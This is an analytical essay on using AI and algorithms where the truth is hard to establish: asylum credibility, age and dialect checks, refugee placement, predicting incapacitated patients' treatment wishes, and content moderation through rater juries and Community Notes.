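Evans Cameron (2019), in *Toward ‘fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments*, argues that nobody can resolve such doubts neutrally. The law has to set how certain an official must be, who loses if the official can't decide, and what to presume at the start. Each choice leads to more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants, or the reverse. Criminal law is openly designed to risk acquitting the guilty rather than convicting the innocent, but the drafters of the Refugee Convention left the matter to each country.

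Evans Cameron's case for favouring claimants depends on an unusual feature of refugee law. A criminal conviction makes a person legally guilty until a court overturns it, even if he did nothing, but a person becomes a refugee by meeting the Convention's definition, whether or not any official recognises it. A country that wrongly refuses a refugee and sends her home has therefore broken its promise not to return refugees to persecution. No country can keep that promise in every case, because officials make mistakes. Evans Cameron concludes that the promise must apply to how countries handle doubt, and that they should design their rules to err in the claimant's favour. Under such rules, an official would accept a claimant's evidence unless convinced that it was a lie.

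A wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful acceptance, which breaks no comparable promise. But this doesn't settle how far officials should favour claimants, and Evans Cameron deliberately avoids giving a ratio, saying only that wrongful refusal is much worse. Suppose 100 claimants each have a 40% chance of being genuine. An official who requires a claim to be more likely true than not would refuse them all, about 40 of them wrongly, while one who gives claimants the benefit of the doubt would accept them all, about 60 wrongly. Accepting them all is better if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, which most people would probably grant when the danger is torture. If only two of the 100 were genuine, it would have to be more than 49 times as bad. A government might also object that generous rules attract false claims. That is an empirical claim, but it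 is hard to test while nobody knows which claims are false.

Canadian judges have taken both sides on which mistake is worse, refusing a real refugee or accepting an unfounded claim. *The Wrong Mistake* (Evans Cameron, 2018) describes Federal Court judgments that treat claimants as ordinary litigants who have to prove their case. A companion chapter, *The Wrong Mistake: Sending a Refugee Home*, collects judgments from the same court that emphasize the "terrifying" consequences of refusing a real refugee. If the law leaves the choice open, politics may influence it. *The Battle for the Wrong Mistake* (Evans Cameron, 2019) uses a former Canadian immigration minister's reforms to illustrate how people can manipulate which risk seems more pressing.

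There is evidence that officials' doubts about asylum claimants are often unreliable. One researcher read hundreds of Canadian refusals and found that the adjudicator had disbelieved the claimant in about 85% of them. Just under two-thirds of those judgments relied partly on the claimant's supposedly implausible response to danger, such as waiting three weeks before fleeing. Yet people often stop thinking much about a danger they are used to. In hundreds of experiments, people who tried to spot liars from their behaviour did only slightly better than chance, as did experienced detectives. Researchers could establish this because they knew who was lying, which an asylum officer doesn't. Truthful claimants may well be more nervous than liars because they have more to lose.

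Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, extend the argument to AI. A prediction system can estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, which should usually be high because there is so little data about refugee claims. Seeing that estimate might make an overconfident official less sure. The official would then refuse more people under rules that resolve doubt against claimants, and accept more under Evans Cameron's rules. So they think such a system would help refugees only if the law changed first. The system would also need calibrated probabilities, and asylum decisions produce hardly any outcomes to calibrate them against.

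### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK has introduced AI tools for narrower tasks than predicting persecution. All Home Office asylum caseworkers got a tool for searching country information in July 2025 and one for summarising interview transcripts in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a critical report from the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, describes both as built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

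The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. Reviewers used the internal scoring system that Tuckett examined to compare samples of decisions caseworkers made with and without the tools, and found similar quality. This is some evidence that the tools don't make the paperwork worse, but the scores are reviewers' opinions of the decisions, so they can't show whether more genuine refugees got protection.

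The result is also less reassuring about summaries than it looks, because the comparison tested only those that had passed a check. During the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Most summaries in live use get no such check. Open Rights Group reports that the ministry's experts examined 0.3% of those produced between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries, or 22%, failed. If the ministry chose those summaries at random, the overall failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, though its reviewers may have been stricter than those in the pilot.

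A summary is easy to check, unlike an asylum decision. Anyone with the transcript can see whether it leaves out the claimant's arrest, an omission that could easily lead to a wrong decision. Claimants are well placed to spot omissions, but the ministry doesn't tell them when it uses the tool. Even an accurate summary is no evidence that the claimant's story is true.

### Age and dialect

Officials may also never be able to establish a claimant's age. When someone without documents says he is under 18 and officers doubt it, they must treat him as a child unless two of them independently judge that his appearance and behaviour very strongly suggest he is "significantly over 18". The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) sets out a plan to give officers an additional estimate from software that analyses a photograph. The ministry is testing the software in 2026 and intends to use it at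 the border in 2027.

Developers train and test age-estimation systems on photos of people whose ages they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests, on about 11 million images from visa applications, border crossings, immigration offices and arrests. On visa photos, the best system is wrong by 3.1 years on average. The Home Office gives an error margin of around 2.5 years for the top systems near the boundary between 16 and 18, which is more than the difference between a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old.

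Those errors are known only for people with documents, which the people in dispute lack. The people in dispute may also look different from those in the tests because they have made a dangerous journey and been photographed in a hurry. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained an internal Home Office report that tested seven systems on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people had photos from their first encounter with officials. These photos were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people, and the ministry couldn't tell whether poor photos or poor health contributed more to the bad estimates. On average, the best system estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18, and its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups.

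Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for Cognitec, the company that won the UK contract. Its system classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in border photos, and more than a third in better photos from an immigration office. Officials could reduce this error by treating people as adults only if their estimated age is well above 18, but then more adults would end up among children. Raising the cut-off can also widen the relative gap between groups. With a cut-off of 18, a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be misclassified as an adult. With a cut-off of 24, fewer 16-year-olds from either group are misclassified, but the West African is more than ten times as likely to be.

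Social workers can provide a further check on people whose age is disputed. Officials judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025, and authorities later decided that 17% of them were children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. But officials sent only a little over half of the 1,885 for a full assessment, so the 17% leaves out any children among the rest. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites a smaller sample from an official inspection, in which local authorities reconsidered 29 people whom officials had treated as adults and found that 22 were children. These findings are serious warnings about the officials' judgment, but they still compare one human judgment with another, better-informed one. When software and a social worker disagree about the age of a boy with no papers, there may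 be no way to settle it. Jha's main concern is that the software would influence a decision made before a social worker is involved. If so, it could also affect who gets the assessment that might expose its mistakes.

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software since 2017 to help check where claimants without valid documents come from. The claimant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates which dialect they are speaking. Its success rate for Arabic dialects was around 80 to 85%, according to early official figures.

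That rate differs from the chance that someone whose dialect seems wrong is lying. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people who say they are Syrian are telling the truth, and the software is right about 85% of both groups. It will wrongly flag 135 Syrians and correctly flag 85 others, so 61% of the people it flags will have told the truth. Dialects also cross borders, and people adjust their speech to the listener. Even when the software is right, it has tested only whether someone is from Syria, not whether they would be in danger there.

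### Placing refugees where they can find work

Algorithms that decide where accepted refugees should live can be tested much more directly. Kirk Bansak, Jeremy Ferwerda, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues described one in *Science* in 2018. It uses records of earlier refugees to estimate how employment depends on the combination of person and place. For example, a French speaker might do much better in Geneva than in Zurich, while another refugee might do equally well in either. The algorithm predicts each new arrival's chance of finding work in every available location, then assigns families to maximize total expected employment within each location's capacity. In simulations on past data, its assignments raised employment by about 40% in the United States and 70% in Switzerland, compared with the actual placements.

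Those gains are estimates, because nobody knows how a refugee sent to Zurich would have done in Geneva. But a government can measure them by using the algorithm to place a random half of new arrivals, placing the others as usual, and comparing how many in each group find jobs. Switzerland began a trial of the method in 2018. An equivalent trial of asylum decisions would mean sending home a random selection of people whom officials believed to be refugees and counting how many came to harm.

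Employment records can't show whether employment was the right thing to maximise. A refugee might prefer to live near relatives, even if it takes longer to find a job. In the American data, success meant having work within about 90 days of arrival, so a nurse who took a job in a meat-packing plant counted as a success, and one who spent the year requalifying did not.

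## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have wanted

There may be no fact about whether an unconscious patient would have refused a ventilator, particularly if she never thought about it. Whether an asylum claimant was tortured, by contrast, is a fact even if no official ever learns it. The patient's doctors and family still have to decide what she would have wanted. Even a perfect forecast of her recovery wouldn't tell them, because two patients with the same prognosis may want opposite things.

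Some people write an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Most people don't, and directives often don't cover the situation that arises. In either case, doctors usually ask a surrogate, typically a close relative, to decide. Researchers have proposed algorithms that would help surrogates or, in some versions, replace them.

### How often relatives get it right

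In many countries, a surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, even if she would want something else for herself or thinks something else would be best for him. This rule is called substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, give the example of a comatose patient who may need dialysis, whose surrogate should try to work out what he would have decided in the circumstances. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the rule into a moral claim that doctors should act on what the patient would have decided and a question about what that decision would have been, and evidence about the patient is relevant only to the question.

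Shalowitz and the same colleagues had earlier reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or CPR in hypothetical scenarios where they couldn't decide for themselves. One scenario described someone who had spent months in a coma after a stroke and probably wouldn't wake up. Each patient's surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom state rules would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

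The usual test measures how well relatives predict what a competent person says about an imagined illness. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that researchers rely on it because nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. The test may also overstate surrogates' accuracy, because surrogates make real decisions under stress and in grief.

A raw percentage can also overstate how well surrogates predict. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs on stroke scenarios. In one, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. A stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it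 is perfect, was only 0.18 for this scenario and −0.02 for one about joining a clinical trial.

Surrogates' own values probably explain some of their errors. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Respondents favoured treatment less often for a patient with dementia (21.5%) than for one without it (39.8%), and the gap was about as large when the patient had requested life-sustaining treatment in an advance directive.

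*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. So when a surrogate's real decision differs from what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate may have been putting well-being first rather than misjudging the patient's preferences.

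The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes predictions more accurate. The review of 16 studies found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* describes research on couples in which care planning didn't predict how well people knew their partners' wishes. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. Accuracy in the studies it covers ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

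### From surveys to a personal model

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule based only on a patient's medical condition could predict her wishes as well as a surrogate, such as a relative. Surveys had found that most Americans wouldn't want life-saving treatment if they could never again reason, remember or communicate, and that many would want it if there was at least a 1% chance of an acceptable recovery. The rule therefore predicted that patients would want treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining those abilities, and otherwise would not. It was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average to predict.

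The rule gives the same answer for everyone in the same condition, so it misjudges patients whose wishes differ from the majority's. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be wrong about any of the others who did want to be kept alive.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would first survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various scenarios. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would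 return a probability. It might estimate that 90% of similar people wouldn't want antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

Critics objected that a patient's age and religion aren't her reasons for wanting anything. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal model in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. With the patient's permission or, failing that, her surrogate's, developers would collect text that she wrote or that describes her, such as emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. They would then fine-tune an existing language model, that is, train it further on this small, specialised set of text. They could give medically relevant text more influence by repeating it more often than, say, her shopping history. Someone would then describe the medical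 situation to the model and ask what she would choose. The model would also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family to be involved.

### What researchers have built so far

Earp's group hadn't finished or formally tested such a model when it replied to its critics in April 2026, but other researchers have tested simpler systems. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want CPR. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a health record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners.

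This is good evidence that software can match or beat relatives on at least one question. But always giving the more common answer might come close to 70.6% too, depending on how many participants wanted CPR.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues tested a GPT-4o system with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Participants entered their goals and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want CPR, saw the system's decision for them and the reasons for it, and then said whether they agreed with it. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, gives this figure for an early prototype that researchers are now extending.

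But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had made the opposite choice before seeing the system's answer, so the system matched participants' initial choices in only 56 cases (75%). Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, though nobody could have known the popular answers beforehand. The system's explanation may have helped the participants who switched see what they really wanted, or they may have given in to a fluent argument. The 75% figure is more relevant to a patient in a coma, who can't change her mind to match the system.

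In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a further test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, and more examples helped little after that. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team notes that such models may be predicting what patients choose on average rather than how one patient differs from another. A personal model would be pointless if it couldn't predict those differences. Current models are much better than GPT-4 in general, so these results don't show the best accuracy now possible.

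### What a prediction could be checked against

The most direct evidence is something the patient once said. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that cites an email the patient, John, sent to a friend in 1990. The friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The email is relevant, but John may have been comforting a friend rather than planning his own death, and he has had decades to change his mind.

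Illness can change what people want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of healthy people's stated preferences, and 30% of those people would give the opposite answer once ill. If the model's errors are unrelated to who changes, it will correctly predict what only 66% of them want once ill (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A test against their earlier statements would still put its accuracy at 90%.

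Patients who recover can say whether they are glad they were treated, but a study of survivors would miss those who died because doctors wrongly withheld treatment. A man who would have refused a ventilator may also be glad to be alive afterwards. His gratitude is a reason to be pleased that doctors treated him, but it doesn't show that he would have agreed beforehand. Earp and colleagues add that severe illness can change someone so much that it is debatable whether the same person is answering.

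The choices of similar people are the easiest to collect, and they can be used to check whether a model's predictions are well calibrated. But even if a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of refusing antibiotics, about one in ten wouldn't refuse, and the model can't identify which ones. The people who answered the survey were also imagining advanced Alzheimer's disease rather than living with it.

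Earp and colleagues propose a better test, which would follow people close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict their preferences from older data, then compare the predictions with what those people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would shorten the time between the statement and the illness, but it couldn't show what anyone wanted while incapacitated.

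### Whether there is a fact to predict

Earp and colleagues mostly treat the difficulty as one of knowledge. On their account, the patient had preferences when she was last competent, but other people can't be sure what they were. That seems right for a patient who had decided whether she would want a ventilator but told nobody.

It is less convincing for S, a 26-year-old woman whose case opens the group's 2024 article. Six months after a cardiac arrest, she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. S had values, but they may not determine an answer. If she would have agreed to tube feeding when a doctor stressed the chance of improvement, but refused it when a doctor stressed the years of dependence, there may be no single choice that she would have made.

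The question is also odd because it is about what S would decide if she could weigh up life in a vegetative state while in one. Surveys replace it with a question people can answer, which is what they would want if this happened to them later, but the two answers may differ.

Researchers can partly test how settled preferences are by studying people who can still answer. If a woman gives the same answer on different days and to different wordings, it is reasonable to say that she has a preference, and a model that predicts otherwise is wrong about her. If she gives one answer two-thirds of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, for no reason anyone can identify, no model can be right more than two-thirds of the time. A participant in Sim and colleagues' study said that "minute nuances" in a scenario could change their choice. That person might still have a definite preference in each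 precise scenario, but families rarely face a situation that anyone can describe so precisely.

Hypothetical preferences therefore seem to be facts for some patients and questions but not others. If a family is told there is a 55% chance that S would refuse tube feeding, that could mean she had a firm view but the evidence about it is weak, or that she would have been torn. More of her emails might help in the first case but not the second.

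### Whether a prediction counts as a choice

Even if a predictor were perfectly accurate, people could still question its authority to decide a patient's treatment. According to Earp and colleagues, the philosopher Stephen John has argued that decisions for a patient should use only the reasons and evidence that she would have considered herself. A prediction based on demographics may fail that test, since few people would refuse a ventilator because they are 70 and have a degree. Another critic, Mainz, points out that patients may care how others decide for them as well as which treatment they get. A woman who wanted her husband to decide doesn't get her wish if software decides, even if he would have made the same choice.

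A personal model would partly answer these objections, because it would draw on the patient's own words and could also predict whom she wanted to decide for her. But its prediction would still be only evidence of what she would have decided, which doctors can reasonably weigh against other evidence. By contrast, a competent patient's refusal of treatment is her own decision, so doctors generally have to comply even if everything they know about her suggested that she would accept.

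A surrogate's answer is often a prediction too, and a fairly inaccurate one, but the law, and sometimes the patient, has given the surrogate the job of deciding. How much accuracy is worth giving up for that reason is a value judgment. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether the decision itself or who makes it matters more. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors to inform judgments about a patient's best interests instead. The prediction then needs less authority, because the decision-maker also considers things other than the patient's likely preferences.

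### Should families use one?

The main reason to use a predictor is that relying on surrogates works poorly. They are wrong about a third of the time even in calm test conditions, and the task can harm them. A speaker on GeriPal, a podcast about the care of older and seriously ill people, cited data suggesting that a quarter to a third of surrogates later have symptoms of post-traumatic stress. One surrogate remembered the doctor's question as whether to kill Dad that day. If a model could show the family the patient's own words, they might feel that they were carrying out a wish instead of ordering a death. Patients with no family may have even more to gain, because a stranger might otherwise decide for them. Six of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' study couldn't name anyone they would trust to make these decisions.

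*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Surrogates wanted to control how decisions were made and worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that predictions might be biased against minority groups.

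The worry about bias has some basis. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, because of both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on such records might correctly predict that a Black patient has no such order, without showing whether he wants to be resuscitated or distrusts the hospital. A personal model with little text to learn from might instead reproduce the views most common in its general training data.

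As with forecasts of recovery, a hospital would rarely discover that a mistaken prediction had led it to withdraw life support. The prediction would comfort the patient's family just as much if it were wrong.

Someone also has to decide how certain doctors must be before they withhold treatment. If withholding treatment from a patient who wanted it is four times as bad as treating one who didn't, doctors should withhold it only when the chance that the patient would refuse is above 80%. The patient might have weighed those errors differently, and a model's estimate of her weighting would be even harder to check than its prediction of her choice.

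The evidence so far supports offering a prediction to a family that wants one, or using it as one source of information about a patient who has no one to speak for them. It doesn't support letting a model settle a dispute like the one between S's husband and parents. Nikola Biller-Andorno and other critics argue that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to resolve their disagreements, and around 70% accuracy on one question about CPR falls well short of that.

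Ballantyne and Style suggested using a personal model earlier, to draft an advance directive that the person can correct while she is still competent. Her corrections would show where the model was wrong, and the directive she signed would be her own choice, though she might still want something different once she was ill. The nine reversals in Sim and colleagues' workshops are a reason for caution even here, since some people may sign the opposite of what they would have written themselves.

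## Content moderation, where the standard is people's own judgment

A website can ask people whether a comment is offensive, whereas nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants. But people disagree, and the website still has to leave the comment up or take it down. AI classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, already made the vast majority of Facebook's moderation decisions when Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, examined how developers test them.

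### How six votes out of ten become a label

To build a classifier for toxic comments (roughly, rude or hateful ones), developers collect comments and pay several people to label each one. They merge the labels, usually by majority vote, and call the result ground truth. They then train the classifier on some of the merged labels and test it on the rest. A widely used dataset from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, contains 1.8 million comments with four to ten raters each.

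Suppose ten people rate a joke about immigrants, and six call it toxic. The merged label is "toxic", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. A classifier that answers "toxic" is scored as fully correct, although four of the ten raters disagree with that answer.

Now suppose the raters came equally from two groups. In one group 80% of people find the joke toxic, and in the other 40% do, so five raters from each would typically give 4 + 2 = 6 votes for "toxic". Ten raters from the more tolerant group would typically give only four, so the label would be "not toxic" and the classifier would be marked wrong for the same answer. Chance can also change the label. If 60% of a large population find the joke toxic, ten people chosen at random will have a majority for "not toxic" about 17% of the time and a tie about 20% of the time.

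Some of this disagreement is carelessness. Gordon and colleagues estimated how much from about 100,000 ratings in the Jigsaw data that people gave to comments they had already seen. When raters were split about 6 to 4, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29% of the time. For a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic, they estimated that 54% of the ratings reflected a stable opinion that it was toxic, 28% a stable opinion that it wasn't, and 18% a slip or a passing mood.

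They then imagined a perfect classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and scored it against each person's stable opinion. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier for risk tools, fell from 1 to 0.73, and a real classifier's fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The perfect classifier missed about half of the stable opinions that a comment was toxic, because most raters found those comments acceptable. On a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, a perfect classifier still agreed with 91% of stable opinions.

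The figure of 0.73 depends on how much disagreement counts as carelessness. The AUC would be 0.70 if none did, and 0.81 with a second method of estimating carelessness. In a check on comments that people had rated at least three times, the correction removed only about a third of the error in the AUC, so the true ceiling may be somewhat above 0.73.

### Who disagrees with whom

Carelessness can't explain all disagreement between raters, because their ratings vary with their beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. They were also more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic, so they weren't simply more tolerant of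 everything.

Race made much less difference. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 for offensiveness and white raters gave them 3.59. So a developer could balance a pool of raters by race and still end up with an unbalanced mix of attitudes. The sample was only fifteen hand-picked posts, but a second study with 571 posts found a similar pattern. Sap and colleagues also found that on anti-Black posts, Perspective API, then a popular toxicity classifier, agreed more closely with raters who scored high on racist beliefs.

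Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item than usual. They had 123 Americans judge whether each of 350 conversations with a chatbot was safe, and kept the ratings of 104. A company expert disagreed with the majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in only 4% was it the reverse. Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce such a one-sided difference, so the expert was probably applying a stricter standard.

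The researchers had excluded the other 19 people for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Excluding careless raters is sensible, but someone who sincerely thought all the conversations were safe would also give them the same label and look careless. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

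Group identity explains only part of the disagreement, because people within a group evidently differ a good deal too. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of participants agreed with Perspective about comments it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Giving each person their own threshold improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for giving each demographic group its own.

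### Language models as moderators

Most of those results are about older classifiers. Perspective API is being phased out, and platforms are turning to large language models that read a written policy along with each post. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted groups had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a "reclaimed" sense, with pride or affection. No model reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of the two uses to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

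The models in this test, including GPT-4o, were old by late 2026, so current ones may do better. But the human raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question. A platform often doesn't know whether that's true, and even a better model can't reliably infer it from one short post.

Newer models are very consistent with themselves. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), 95 to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how detailed its instructions were. But when Gemma 4 labelled content rude, Qwen 3.5 often labelled it safe. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and didn't consistently prefer either model's reading of the policy.

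Using a single model removes much of the noise that comes from having many moderators. Similar posts are then more likely to get the same treatment, which is fairer. But this consistency also makes the remaining disagreement easier to overlook, because the model's verdicts all reflect one interpretation of the policy.

The operator can also change that interpretation with a short instruction. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models political personas and measured agreement between them using kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. On one dataset, a large Llama model's average kappa was 0.56 between personas with the same ideology and 0.39 between personas with different ones. Choosing a persona can therefore have the same effect as choosing a pool of raters.

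### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that makes the choice of raters explicit. The method is designed for datasets that record each rater's characteristics, such as gender, race and political affiliation, and it works in four steps.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts how a subscriber would rate a film.

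2. The operator describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black.

3. The software fills the seats with raters who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages them. It repeats this many times with different raters.

4. It reports the verdict of the median jury and how often other juries with the same composition would have disagreed. It can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

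If each group had six seats, about seven of the twelve jurors would call the joke about immigrants toxic (0.8 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2), so the jury would too. If the operator gave the stricter group only two seats, the number would fall to 5.6 and the jury would probably allow the joke.

The researchers trained the system on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The share of non-white people on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and this change in composition changed 14% of the classifications.

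That 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. Researchers can test only how accurately the software predicts individual jurors' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer. An error of 0.62 is still large when a rating of 1 is enough to make a comment toxic. Averaging over twelve jurors reduces random errors, but it wouldn't help if the software misjudged a whole group in the same direction, perhaps because few of its members were in the data.

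Choosing the jury is a value judgment, like choosing how much weight the kidney system gives to skipping the waiting list. An operator who wanted to leave abuse online could pick twelve people who find almost nothing abusive. This would be easy to see if the operator published the jury's composition.

### Publishing what opponents agree on

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers, rather than raters picked by an operator, rate the notes. X publishes a note when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging.

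Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they built at Twitter. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoints and generosity don't explain. The 2022 version published a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

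The software estimates each person's viewpoint by finding the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who tend to agree get similar values. It has no information about anyone's politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting scale closely matches the political left and right.

To keep the values small, the software also adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. Because the penalty on i is five times as heavy, the software attributes a note's popularity to its slant wherever slant can explain the ratings.

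In the invented example below, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. All raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.5.

| Ratings | Share who found the note helpful | Note's score, i_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine on the left say helpful, one on the right says unhelpful | 90% | 0.00 | No |
| Ten on the left say helpful | 100% | 0.08 | No |
| Five on each side say helpful | 100% | 0.49 | Yes |

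The ten left-wing ratings in the middle row could mean that the note is good or that it favours the left. Because of the lighter penalty, the software treats slant as the likelier explanation until someone on the right rates the note. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have published all three notes.

Wojcik and colleagues showed some people posts with notes that the algorithm had scored highly, and showed others the same posts without the notes. Those who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the posts' misleading claims. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the post. The algorithm only partly bridged the partisan divide, since nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful but only about half of Republicans did.

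Agreement between opponents is also different from truth. Both sides may like a note that repeats a common misconception, and one side may reject a correct note because it is unwelcome. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system, cites a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That is encouraging, at least for a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes stayed hidden because one side voted against them.

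### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them, and X opened the system to AI writers that September. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, a single AI writer built by the Community Notes team produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those published. Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI, and 30% had notes only from people.

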